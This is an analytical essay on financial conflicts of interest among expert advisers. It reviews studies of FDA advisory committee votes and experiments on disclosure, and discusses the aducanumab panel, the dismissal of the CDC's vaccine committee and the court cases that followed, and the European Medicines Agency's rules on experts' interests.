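The FDA then paid Eastern Research Group, the consultancy behind the 2007 study of advisers' expertise, to extend the analysis. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, covered 172 product meetings up to early 2008, including some on vaccines and medical devices. Among meetings without unanimous votes, excluding members with ties to the company whose product was under review from the count made the result less favorable to the product at 19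 meetings and more favorable at 18.

Outcomes like that of the painkiller meeting were rare. In the larger sample, removing everyone with a conflict changed the outcome at seven of 139 meetings, and six of those changes made or broke a tie. The only clear reversal was a 9–6 vote in 2007 in favour of giving the vaccine FluMist to young children.

A better test compares members who attended the same meeting. Lurie and colleagues calculated a relative risk, which is the share of members with a tie who voted for the drug divided by the share of members without one who did. A value above 1 means members with ties were more favourable. For ties to the sponsor, the relative risk was 0.74, but only 11 meetings were suitable and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so the result is compatible with members with ties being either substantially more or substantially less favourable.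 For ties to a competitor, it was 1.20, with an interval from 1.12 to 1.28.

The second figure is odd because an adviser who consults for a rival would seem to gain if the committee turned the drug down, yet these advisers were more likely to support it. The FDA cited this to argue that advisers tended to vote against their own financial interests. Ackerley and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger sample, though less clearly. Their relative risk for competitor ties was 1.13, with an interval that just included 1. Members with competitor ties cast 95 favourable votes, compared with about 82 in a simulation where ties made no difference, and chance would not easily explain the gap.

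Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had more data and separated the ties more finely. She analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor were more likely to favour it than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49, *p* = 0.03). At that ratio, if an adviser without ties had a 60 percent chance of voting for the sponsor, an adviser with ties only to the sponsor would have a 69 percent chance. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

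The type of tie also seemed to matter. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds ratio for a favourable vote was 4.97, which would raise a 60 percent chance of such a vote to 88 percent. Owning part of the sponsor or giving paid talks for it was also associated with favourable votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). Members who had taken honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less favourable to the sponsor than members with no ties.

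Pham-Kanter's contrast between exclusive and multiple ties, which has become the best-known result in this literature, is less secure than it looks. One estimate was statistically significant and the other was not, but that doesn't establish that the two differ. A rough calculation from the published *p*-values suggests that a gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily arise by chance. The advisory-board figure is more striking, but she tested several types of tie, and some of those groups were probably small.

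| Study | Meetings with votes | Ties to the sponsor | Ties to competitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lurie and colleagues | 76 | No clear effect (relative risk 0.74) | More favourable to the drug (1.20) |
| Ackerley and colleagues (2009) | 172 | No clear effect (relative risk 0.85) | Somewhat more favourable (1.13) |
| Pham-Kanter | 379 | More favourable if exclusive (odds ratio 1.49) | No detectable effect |

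All of these studies concern financial conflicts. After joining the FDA, Lurie worked on a study of advisers with appearance authorizations at meetings between 2008 and 2014. In his 2024 testimony for CSPI, he said that the study had found no association between these authorizations and votes. He called this "reassuring" but said the study was "not highly powered". A study with little statistical power would probably miss a modest bias, so this result rules out only a large one.

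### Knowledge, selection and bias

Suppose an adviser who consults for a drug's maker votes to approve the drug. The fees may have swayed her. But she may also have learned from working on the drug that it is effective, or the company may have hired her because she already thought well of it. All three explanations would produce the same correlation between ties and votes, but the FDA should respond to them differently, because excluding her would remove a bias in the first case and useful knowledge in the second.

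Neither Lurie nor Ackerley and their colleagues found that advisers with ties to a competitor tended to vote against the drug, as they would if money simply pulled advisers towards whoever paid them. The results fit better with Lurie's suggestion that advisers with ties to any company are fairly sympathetic to the industry in general. They may well have been sympathetic before anyone paid them. Yet general sympathy should also make advisers with ties to both sides more favourable to the drug, and Pham-Kanter found no clear sign of this.

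Her results are closer to what bias would produce, since someone who works for both the sponsor and its rivals has less reason to please either. But they could also reflect whom companies hire. The specialists every company wants may be the best informed, while those who advise only one company may share its enthusiasm for the product. The high odds ratio for advisory boards could also reflect selection, because companies choose who sits on those boards. Comparing the same adviser's votes before and after she took a company's money would be more informative.

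Selection is easier to see among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases where a sponsor had flown in a speaker, and companies have little reason to fly in critics. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review of 18 studies, found that speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to give favourable testimony, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. It found mixed evidence on committee members, whom the FDA chooses.

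In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara fitted a statistical model of voting that estimates each adviser's skill separately from any bias associated with financial ties. This is possible in principle because a biased adviser votes yes more often on all drugs, while a skilled one does so mainly on good ones. They found that advisers with industry ties were both more skilled and more likely to vote for a drug, and that removing the ties would change the votes only slightly. A drug's true quality is unknown at the time of the vote, so such estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

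Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that approval votes became more common as waivers fell after Congress capped them in 2007. If advisers with ties had been pushing committees towards approval, such votes should have become less common as those advisers left. The average expertise of committee members also dropped sharply, which is the best evidence that strict screening reduces committees' expertise. However, this compares two periods, and the drugs that came before the committees may also have changed. Cooper and Golec found a weak link between ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's own narrow measure of conflicts, and the opposite when they used a broader measure.

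In earlier work they had tried to judge whether the votes were right. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees: Conflicts of Interest and Voting Relative to Benchmarks*, reported that members with conflicts were about 40 percent less likely to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. They treated this as a sign of better judgement. But an adviser who voted for everything would never disagree with an approval, so the figure alone can't distinguish good judgement from leniency. The FDA had also heard the committee's advice before it decided. On their other benchmark, whether votes matched what stock market investors had expected, members with and without conflicts did equally well. (A Pfizer lawyer sat on the board of the institute that published the report, which is a conflict of interest in its own right.)

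All these estimates describe advisers whom the FDA had already screened. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might have excluded people with serious ties to the sponsor more often than people with ties to competitors. A small effect among the remaining advisers therefore doesn't show that the effect would have been as small among those excluded.

On balance, the evidence of bias is weak for advisers with industry ties in general and moderate for those with ties only to the sponsor. That is a reason to be stricter about exclusive ties, especially seats on a sponsor's advisory board, than about the same amount of money from several firms. The FDA's 2008 guidance instead set its main cutoff at $50,000, whatever the source.

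### Advice about jars of coins

Disclosure doesn't require choosing between these explanations. It works only if listeners discount the adviser's advice by roughly the right amount and she doesn't change that advice because she has disclosed her ties. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) and found problems with each.

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon and assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which an experimenter passed to an estimator. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses.

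One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. For half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a line in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser made money. All advisers also gave a private estimate and were rewarded for its accuracy, so the experimenters could see how far the advice differed from what the adviser believed. The averages below come from Cain's dissertation, which has the same title as the article.

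| Average per jar | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers' suggestions exceeded their private estimates by about $3.30 when their conflict was undisclosed and by about $7.10 when it was disclosed. The estimators became more wary, and the gap between suggestion and guess widened by about $2.50 (not a statistically significant change), but this was too little to offset the $4 rise in the suggestions. The estimators' errors grew, and they tended to earn less while the advisers earned more.

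Cain acknowledged that inflated advice sometimes pushed guesses in the experiment towards the truth, because people tend to underestimate coins in a jar. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and with disclosure the average guess was almost exactly right. Individual guesses were further off, because some estimators trusted the advice and others relied on their own poor view of the jar.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment, with 261 people and four houses near the campus. Advisers knew what similar homes had sold for, kept the same partner for all four rounds, and had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,000 when it was secret and $255,000 when they disclosed it. They exaggerated more after disclosing even though they had something to lose from being distrusted and a partner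 who could learn from experience. This time the estimators discounted the advice by a statistically significant amount, which tended to make their guesses more accurate.

Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset how much they expect listeners to discount their advice, and that disclosure may ease their conscience because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

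Listeners fail to compensate partly because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. In another test that Cain described, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect.

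### When disclosure improved advice

Other experimenters have found that disclosure can make advice more honest. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, cite work by Church and Kuang, by Koch and Schmidt, and by Sah herself. These experiments changed the adviser's situation in ways the coin-jar research did not.

The students with the coin jars had no say in how they were paid. In a 2014 study, Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers turn down incentives that created a conflict. Without disclosure, 63 percent accepted the incentives, but only 33 percent did when they would have to disclose the conflict (Medical Xpress, 2014). As a result, advice in the disclosure group was significantly less biased. When Sah and Loewenstein imposed the conflict, disclosure made the advice more biased, as it had in 2005.

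Another difference was what advisers thought their role required. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argued that disclosure reminds advisers of their professional norms, so it makes advice less biased where the norm is to put clients first and more biased where everyone is expected to look after themselves. People playing an adviser in a laboratory tend to see it as a game with money at stake. Experts with long professional training tend to give less biased advice when they disclose a conflict, according to an account of Sah's work in Firstlinks, an investment newsletter.

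If Sah is right, the coin-jar result may barely apply to an oncologist on a public committee. But Daylian Cain, who led the original experiment, disagrees. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and norms have reduced the harm from disclosure in some experiments, but object that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Much of the bias in medicine is probably unintentional. If a doctor sincerely believes she is being fair, reminding her of her duty to patients can't stop her lying and her listeners can't detect a lie, because she isn't telling one.

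That objection is weaker against Sah and Loewenstein's result about refusing conflicts, because an adviser doesn't have to recognise her own bias to decide that a consulting fee isn't worth the embarrassment. Disclosure may therefore work better at deterring experts from forming ties than at warning listeners, provided that experts can turn the work down. That is harder when the company controls access to the product.

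Listeners can also respond to disclosure in ways that have little to do with accuracy. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would hurt the adviser or imply that she was dishonest. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes how listeners may instead take a disclosed tie as a sign of expertise and trust the adviser more. It recommends that a third party make the disclosure and that listeners have time to deliberate.

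### Disclosure at the FDA

The FDA already follows part of this advice. An official reads out the members' conflicts at the start of a meeting, so advisers don't have to announce their own, and the FDA's staff make the final decision later. The staff also have the trial data and their own training, unlike an estimator who has ten seconds to look at a jar, so they should depend less on any one adviser and feel less pressure to please her. The other committee members, however, have to vote that day, in a room with colleagues whose conflicts they have just heard about.

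A change in FDA guidance in January 2002 gives some idea of how disclosure works in practice. Before then, the FDA usually disclosed only that a member had a waiver. The new guidance required it to disclose, for meetings on specific products, the type of interest, its rough value and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that the FDA soon disclosed these details for at least 94 percent of conflicts. But the rates of conflicts and recusals hardly changed, so fuller disclosure did not produce anything like the fall in conflicts that Sah and Loewenstein saw in the laboratory. Many advisers would have formed their ties years earlier, for reasons unrelated to the FDA.

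The guidance did not require the FDA to name the competitor, and the FDA went from naming it in 54 percent of competitor conflicts to naming it in 1 percent. Listeners could now learn that an adviser had earned up to $10,000 from a rival firm, but usually not which firm. That would have made it hard to judge whether she stood to gain if the drug was rejected.

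## Two US panels that lost members over conflicts

The FDA seldom explains a recusal, and most go unnoticed. The trade press covered the November 2020 recusal of David Knopman, a Mayo Clinic neurologist, because he was a known critic of the drug his committee was about to review.

### The aducanumab committee

The drug was aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had tested it in two trials of identical design. The drug showed some positive results in EMERGE but failed to slow patients' decline in ENGAGE. The company picked out the ENGAGE patients who had received a high dose and argued that their results supported EMERGE. Statisticians distrust such post hoc analyses because anyone who looks at enough subgroups after a trial will probably find one that did well.

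Knopman had been a site investigator for ENGAGE, running the trial at one of its locations. Fierce Biotech's *Biogen wins reprieve as critic recused from aducanumab panel* reported that the FDA had removed him a few days before the meeting, citing "conflicts of interest", but Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo neurologist among 2 FDA panel members who resigned* says he recused himself. Endpoints News' *PS* asked whether anyone at Biogen had requested his removal and got a "no comment".

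By then Knopman had argued publicly, in comments to the FDA and in a paper with co-authors, that Biogen's data did not meet the agency's standards and that the company could easily run another trial to settle the matter. Michael Carome of Public Citizen also quoted him, according to Fierce Biotech's *AdComm exodus*.

The reported reason for excluding Knopman was his role in the trial, which would equally have excluded an investigator who favoured the drug or had no opinion of it. The usual worry is that a company's trial investigators will favour its drug, and Knopman plainly didn't. A better argument for excluding him was what the National Academies called intellectual bias, since he had told the FDA how it should decide before the committee met. Biogen could reasonably have objected to him on that ground.

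Companies want leading specialists to run their trials, so in a small field such a rule may disqualify many of the people who understand the drug best, whatever they think of it. A company could in principle keep a likely critic off a panel by recruiting them as an investigator, though nobody has shown that Biogen did this.

The committee met without Knopman on November 6 and still voted against the drug. FluTrackers' *3 FDA Committee Members Resign Over Alzheimer’s Drug Approval* reports that ten of 11 members voted against and one was uncertain, while Medical Design Sourcing's *Three members of FDA advisory committee resign after aducanumab approval* reports eight against and one undecided. The committee faced more than one question about the data, so the two counts probably come from different votes. On either count, one more vote against the drug would not have changed the outcome.

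The panel reached this view even though the FDA had signalled before the meeting that it saw "substantial evidence of effectiveness", according to Drug Discovery and Development. The agency had also combined its briefing document with Biogen's. Oakes (2020), in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, reported that some members found it hard to separate the FDA's opinion from the company's, and that the committee objected to how the agency had framed its questions. The FDA's own staff disagreed with each other, with a critical statistical review and a glowing neurological one, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*.

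Knopman's absence may have done little harm, because the main doubts were about two trials that contradicted each other and an analysis that Biogen had devised afterwards. A good statistician can judge those without having treated Alzheimer's patients. Three members of the panel (Caleb Alexander, Scott Emerson and Aaron Kesselheim) later argued against approval in the Journal of the American Medical Association in March 2021, according to Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab*. The panel would have needed someone like Knopman much more if only the doctors who ran the trials could have noticed the weakness.

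His arguments were also available in writing. The FDA could perhaps have heard him as a guest speaker too, which would have let the panel use his knowledge with his ties openly disclosed.

### The approval and the resignations

The FDA approved aducanumab on June 7, 2021, under accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early signs that it is likely to help, before trials have confirmed the benefit. The same day, Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, sent the committee's chair a memo, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021), in which he thanked the members for their "candid discussion" and called their input "invaluable". Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency had followed its usual course for cases where the data are not straightforward. She said it had examined the trial findings closely and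 listened to patients as well as to the committee.

Three members of the committee resigned. Joel Perlmutter, a neurologist at Washington University, left first and complained that the FDA had approved the drug without further discussion with its advisers. Knopman, whom a conflict rule had kept from voting, left next because he was disappointed at how the FDA had treated the advice of the people who did vote. He told the Washington Post that he did not want to be part of "a sham process". Kesselheim, a Harvard professor, was the third to resign.

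Since the FDA went against the committee's advice, the choice of members had little effect on the outcome. Critics were more concerned about the agency's staff. In its *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020), Public Citizen complained that the FDA and Biogen had collaborated closely during the review, and said that Dunn had probably played a key part. Public Citizen opposed the drug, and working closely with a company is not a financial tie. But if the collaboration did affect the FDA's judgement, stricter screening of outside advisers could not have helped.

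### Kennedy's case for dismissing a whole committee

On June 9, 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. The committee's recommendations influence what insurers cover once the CDC adopts them. Since 1993, the committee has also decided which vaccines a federal programme for children will pay for.

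Kennedy set out his reasons in a Wall Street Journal article that his department, HHS, republished. He cited a congressional investigation from 2000, which found that the CDC had given conflict-of-interest waivers to every member of the committee. Of the eight members who voted in 1997 on guidelines for Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine that its maker later withdrew because of severe side effects, four had financial ties to companies developing rival vaccines. (Such ties would not necessarily lead members to vote against Rotashield, because recommending the first vaccine of its kind may open the market for later ones.) In 2009 the department's inspector general found omissions in 97 percent of members' disclosure forms, and Kennedy said that the CDC had done nothing significant about them.

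Kennedy wrote that these conflicts persisted and that most current members had received substantial funding from drug companies. He thought most of them probably meant to serve the public, and he did not accuse them of corruption, but he said they were immersed in a system whose incentives and habits of thought enforced "a narrow pro-industry orthodoxy". He promised that the new members would not work directly for the vaccine industry.

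Kennedy also gave a reason unrelated to money, which was that the Trump administration could not appoint a majority until 2028 unless he removed the current members. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and in the official announcement HHS (2025) accused it of trying to "lock in public health ideology".

Georges Benjamin, who ran the American Public Health Association, called the firings a "coup", and the president of the American Medical Association warned that they could speed the return of preventable diseases, according to Epocrates. One of the dismissed members told HealthDay (2025) that the allegations of conflicts were false.

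### How common the conflicts were

Two months after the dismissals, Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025) published a count of conflicts in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*. They covered 99 voting meetings of the CDC's committee from 2000 to 2024, using members' disclosures compiled by HHS, and 86 meetings of the FDA's vaccine committee. Genevieve Kanter had written the 2014 study of FDA votes under the name Pham-Kanter, and Peter Lurie had led the 2006 study.

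The average share of the CDC committee's members who reported a conflict at each meeting fell from 42.8 percent in 2000 to 5.0 percent in 2024.

| Average share of CDC committee members at a meeting | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported conflict | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research funding | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Work on a trial's safety or end-point review | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
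| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Shares, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Recused | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% |

About 14 members voted at a typical meeting in the last period, so 6.2 percent is less than one member per meeting. Most of the remaining conflicts were research grants. Personal financial ties, such as consulting fees and shares, had almost disappeared.

Kennedy's history was therefore accurate but out of date. At his confirmation hearing earlier in 2025, he had said that 97 percent of the committee's members had conflicts, according to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*. In his article, he used the same figure for the share of forms with omissions, but a member can leave a box blank without having a conflict. Of the 17 people he dismissed, only one had reported potential conflicts, according to Think Global Health.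 She was a paediatrician who had run vaccine trials and had recused herself from discussions and decisions on those vaccines.

Kanter and colleagues thought that their figures for the CDC's committee were, if anything, too high. Members may have reported past ties, or ties that the government would not count as conflicts. In an account by the USC Schaeffer Center, where she works, Kanter gave the example of industry money for research on insurance coverage. The figures could also be too low, since members filled in the forms themselves and the inspector general had found so many of them incomplete. Checking the forms against payment records would have been a stronger test. But under-reporting would have had to grow enormously to produce a fall from 43 percent to 5 percent.

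The rate for the FDA's vaccine committee was lower still, at 1.9 percent in 2016–2024, but the two rates are not comparable. For the FDA, the researchers counted waivers, which left out people the agency had excluded because of a conflict. The FDA committee's recusal rate in those years was 8.1 percent, four times the CDC committee's.

Kanter and colleagues suggest that the 2007 cap on waivers and closer public scrutiny may have driven the decline. The cap applied only to the FDA, so it cannot directly explain why conflicts also fell at the CDC. The researchers did not measure whether later members knew as much as their predecessors.

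Lurie has documented industry ties on federal panels for two decades, so he had little reason to play them down. He agreed with Kennedy that conflicts are an important issue but said Kennedy was wrong to think they were common on these committees.

A count of financial ties can't test Kennedy's broader complaint about orthodoxy. Seventeen people with no money from industry may still have trained in the same departments and come to trust the same evidence. The two sides disagreed about whether that amounts to bias or knowledge.

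### The new members

HHS scheduled the committee's next meeting for June 25, sixteen days after the dismissals. Candidates for the old committee had gone through vetting that could take years, and the dismissed member who spoke to HealthDay said the new ones had skipped it. Democrats on the Senate's health committee complained that Kennedy had given a platform to "conspiracy theorists", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*.

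That is a partisan verdict. Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston appointed by Biden, later reached a similar one, concluding that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people for a committee of vaccine experts (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

Kennedy's promise about their finances was also narrower than an ordinary conflict rule. It excluded people who worked directly for vaccine makers. But lawyers who sue those companies also pay vaccine experts, and someone they had paid to testify could meet Kennedy's condition and still have a financial interest in what the committee decided. The FDA's disclosure form asks about expert-witness work, and Kanter and colleagues counted it as a conflict at the CDC's committee.

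In September 2025 the new committee recommended against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on the hepatitis B schedule, as Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*. It later downgraded the recommendations for giving newborns the hepatitis B vaccine and for COVID-19 shots. On January 5, 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children.

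### The court order and the empty committee

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) describes the suit as a challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. On March 16, 2026, Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving, set aside the votes the committee had taken under Kennedy, and blocked the CDC's January cuts. He found that Kennedy's appointments broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be balanced.

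The legal commentator Jonathan Turley (2026) was scornful, pointing out in *Murphy's Law* that the Supreme Court had twice rebuked the same judge, Murphy, over immigration cases. Those rebukes don't bear on whether the appointees were qualified.

The government appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on October 6, its lawyer argued that the order had paralysed the committee, because a judge might block any new members as well. Some of the three appeal judges had doubts about the order. David Barron, the chief judge, said Murphy's order did not explain why the law allowed the block or what harm it was meant to prevent. The medical groups' lawyer replied that the order protected public health. The groups had earlier accused HHS of stalling the appeal for months before asking the court to hurry, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

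Between the order and the October hearing the committee did not meet at all, and it cancelled two meetings. Rochelle Walensky, a Harvard professor of medicine, listed what it had left undecided, in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). It had not considered an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak, for instance, or updated its advice on seasonal respiratory vaccines. Medical societies had published recommendations of their own. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called these a "Band-Aid" and said that the societies lacked the resources to replace a working committee. (The magazine belongs to the Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the groups that sued.)

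In June 2026, HHS gave the committee a new charter that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines and put more weight on alternative ways of preventing disease. Critics feared that this would let Kennedy restrict vaccine access further, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. HHS is taking nominations for new members until December 31, 2026, and the Infectious Diseases Society has encouraged qualified experts to apply.

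### Removing ties and removing opinions

The squared-error sum shows how little Kennedy could gain by removing financial ties alone. In the earlier hypothetical, an expert's random error has a standard deviation of 4 and a tie to a company adds a bias of 3. One such tie among 17 members shifts the panel's average by 3/17, or about 0.18, which adds only 0.03 to its expected squared error. Even 0.03 overstates the effect, because the member with the tie had recused herself where it mattered. If the 17 replacements know less and have a standard deviation of 6, the variance of their average rises from 0.9 to 2.1, and it rises further if their errors tend to run in the same direction.

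Kennedy's argument is stronger if the whole committee shared a bias. If all 17 members leaned 3 points towards industry, the old panel's error would be 9.9, compared with 2.1 for an unbiased but less expert panel. But if members' errors were also correlated at 0.5 within each panel, the old panel would have the slightly smaller error, at 17.5 against 19.1. The case for replacing every member therefore depends on the old committee having a large shared bias, and on the replacements thinking independently and having no shared bias. This last condition is hard to meet when one official chooses all the replacements because he dislikes the old committee's outlook.

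One test of whether a conflict rule is really about conflicts is whether it would have removed the same people if they had held the opposite opinions. Knopman's recusal passes, because the stated reason would have applied equally to a site investigator who favoured aducanumab. Kennedy's dismissals mostly fail, because 16 of the 17 members had disclosed nothing that a rule about ties could have caught. The other member was already recusing herself, which was the remedy for her conflict.

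A new government may have good reasons to want advisers with a different outlook, and Kennedy openly said he wanted a majority. But the government has to defend that change on its merits, including whether the new advisers know enough to do the job. By describing the change as a conflict-of-interest measure, it avoids that argument. It also makes later, real conflicts harder to deal with, because experts who have seen a disclosure website used against their colleagues have less reason to fill in the form candidly, or to serve at all.

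## Expert conflicts at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, has rules that set out in advance what each type of tie prevents an expert from doing. It has no equivalent of the FDA's waivers. Two companies that had failed to get a drug approved went to court over how the EMA applied its rules. Both complained about experts who were working on competing drugs.

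The EMA gives an opinion on each drug, and the European Commission makes the decision. The opinion comes from the agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, whose members are mostly longstanding employees of national drug regulators. The FDA's committees, by contrast, are made up of academics and hospital doctors. When the EMA's committee needs more specialised knowledge, it consults an advisory group of outside experts, which meets in private. A company that receives a negative opinion can request a re-examination and ask the committee to consult one of these groups. The shortage of experts without ties mainly affects the advisory groups.

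### What each tie rules out

EU law forbids the EMA's experts to have interests in the drug industry that could affect their impartiality, and requires the agency to provide the best possible scientific advice. The current policy, which the agency has applied since May 2025, is meant to meet both requirements (European Medicines Agency, 2024). Experts declare their interests, and the agency classes each declaration as showing direct interests, indirect interests or none. Direct interests include jobs, consulting work and shares. Indirect interests include running a company's clinical trial at a hospital, or having a spouse who works for a drug company.

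Staff then decide what the expert may do, based on the type of interest, whether it has ended and the expert's role. These are the main restrictions on ordinary members of committees and advisory groups:

| Interest in a drug company | Grade | While it lasts | For three years afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee, or consultant on general matters | Direct | No EMA work | No work on that company's drugs |
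| Consultant on a particular drug | Direct | No committee work; in advisory groups, no work on that drug or others for the same condition | No work on that drug |
| Shares or patents | Direct | No EMA work | No restriction |
| Investigator in a company's trial | Indirect | No work on that drug or others for the same condition | No work on that drug |
| Close relative with a direct interest | Indirect | No work on that company's drugs | No restriction |
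| Company grant to the expert's institution for the expert's work | Indirect | Full part, but cannot lead the assessment of that company's drugs | No restriction |

Committee chairs and rapporteurs (the members who lead a drug's assessment) face stricter limits. The EMA publishes every expert's declaration and CV on its website, whereas the FDA keeps its advisers' forms confidential.

An expert who sells her shares in a company can take full part the next day, while one who finishes a trial as an investigator cannot work on that drug for three years. This makes some sense, because selling the shares ends her stake in the company's success, but an investigator may remain attached to a drug long after the trial.

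If only a few people have the knowledge the EMA needs, and all of them have disqualifying ties, it can invite one as an "expert witness". The witness gives written or oral evidence but can't join the discussion or help reach conclusions. A witness who appears in person may attend only the part of the meeting at which the company is present, and the company can ask questions. This gives the EMA the expert's knowledge without letting the expert influence the deliberations in private.

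### Aplidin and the university hospital

In 2016 the Spanish company Pharma Mar applied to sell Aplidin, a drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The EU had designated it an orphan drug, a status for treatments for rare diseases. The committee gave a negative opinion because it thought the company had not sufficiently shown that the drug was safe and effective. Pharma Mar asked for a re-examination, and in March 2018 the committee consulted its advisory group on cancer. Eleven experts and two patient representatives attended. The committee then confirmed its opinion, and the Commission refused to authorise the drug that July.

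Two of the 11 experts were professors employed by the same university hospital. The hospital housed a cell therapy centre that manufactured CellProtect, a rival treatment for myeloma, and ran its early trials. One, an oncologist, chaired the meeting. His duties included proposing the additional experts and making sure they had no conflicts. The other, a haematologist, was one of those additional experts. He had declared that he was a consultant on CellProtect and an investigator for two other rival drugs.

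EU law requires a procedure to offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about possible bias, a requirement known as objective impartiality. Pharma Mar therefore did not need to accuse either man of actual bias, and it did not. In *Pharma Mar v Commission* (2020), the General Court found such a doubt. The EMA's rules treated anyone who controlled a drug company as a drug company. The evidence suggested that the hospital controlled the centre, so both professors appeared to be working for a drug company. The haematologist's own work on rival drugs strengthened the doubt. The court annulled the refusal.

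Germany and Estonia appealed because this reading would have disqualified a large part of their medical workforce. Estonia's only university hospital, in Tartu, employed 4,656 people, of whom four made medicines. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, at most 100 of 20,900 employees worked in its commercial manufacturing units. *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) overturned the General Court's ruling. It held that a university hospital is a research organisation, even if it controls a unit that counts as a drug company, and that only people who work for or with that unit are barred. Excluding the hospital's other staff would risk a shortage of experts, especially on orphan drugs. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the haematologist's work on rival drugs should have excluded him.

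### Hopveus and the competing drug

The Court of Justice dealt with rival drugs nine months later, in a case about Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence made by D & A Pharma. After a negative opinion in 2019, the company asked for a re-examination, and the committee convened an advisory group. One member was the principal investigator for the European trial of AD04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence, and another was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen on particular products. The committee's second opinion was also negative, and the Commission refused to authorise the drug.

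The EMA's rules at the time took little account of experts' interests in a drug's competitors. Such interests counted only if the drug had one or two competitors, and then restricted only chairs, rapporteurs and others in leading roles. The EMA reasoned that competition in a crowded market diluted any one expert's interest. A principal investigator could even discuss the drug he was testing, as long as he took no part in the final deliberations and vote.

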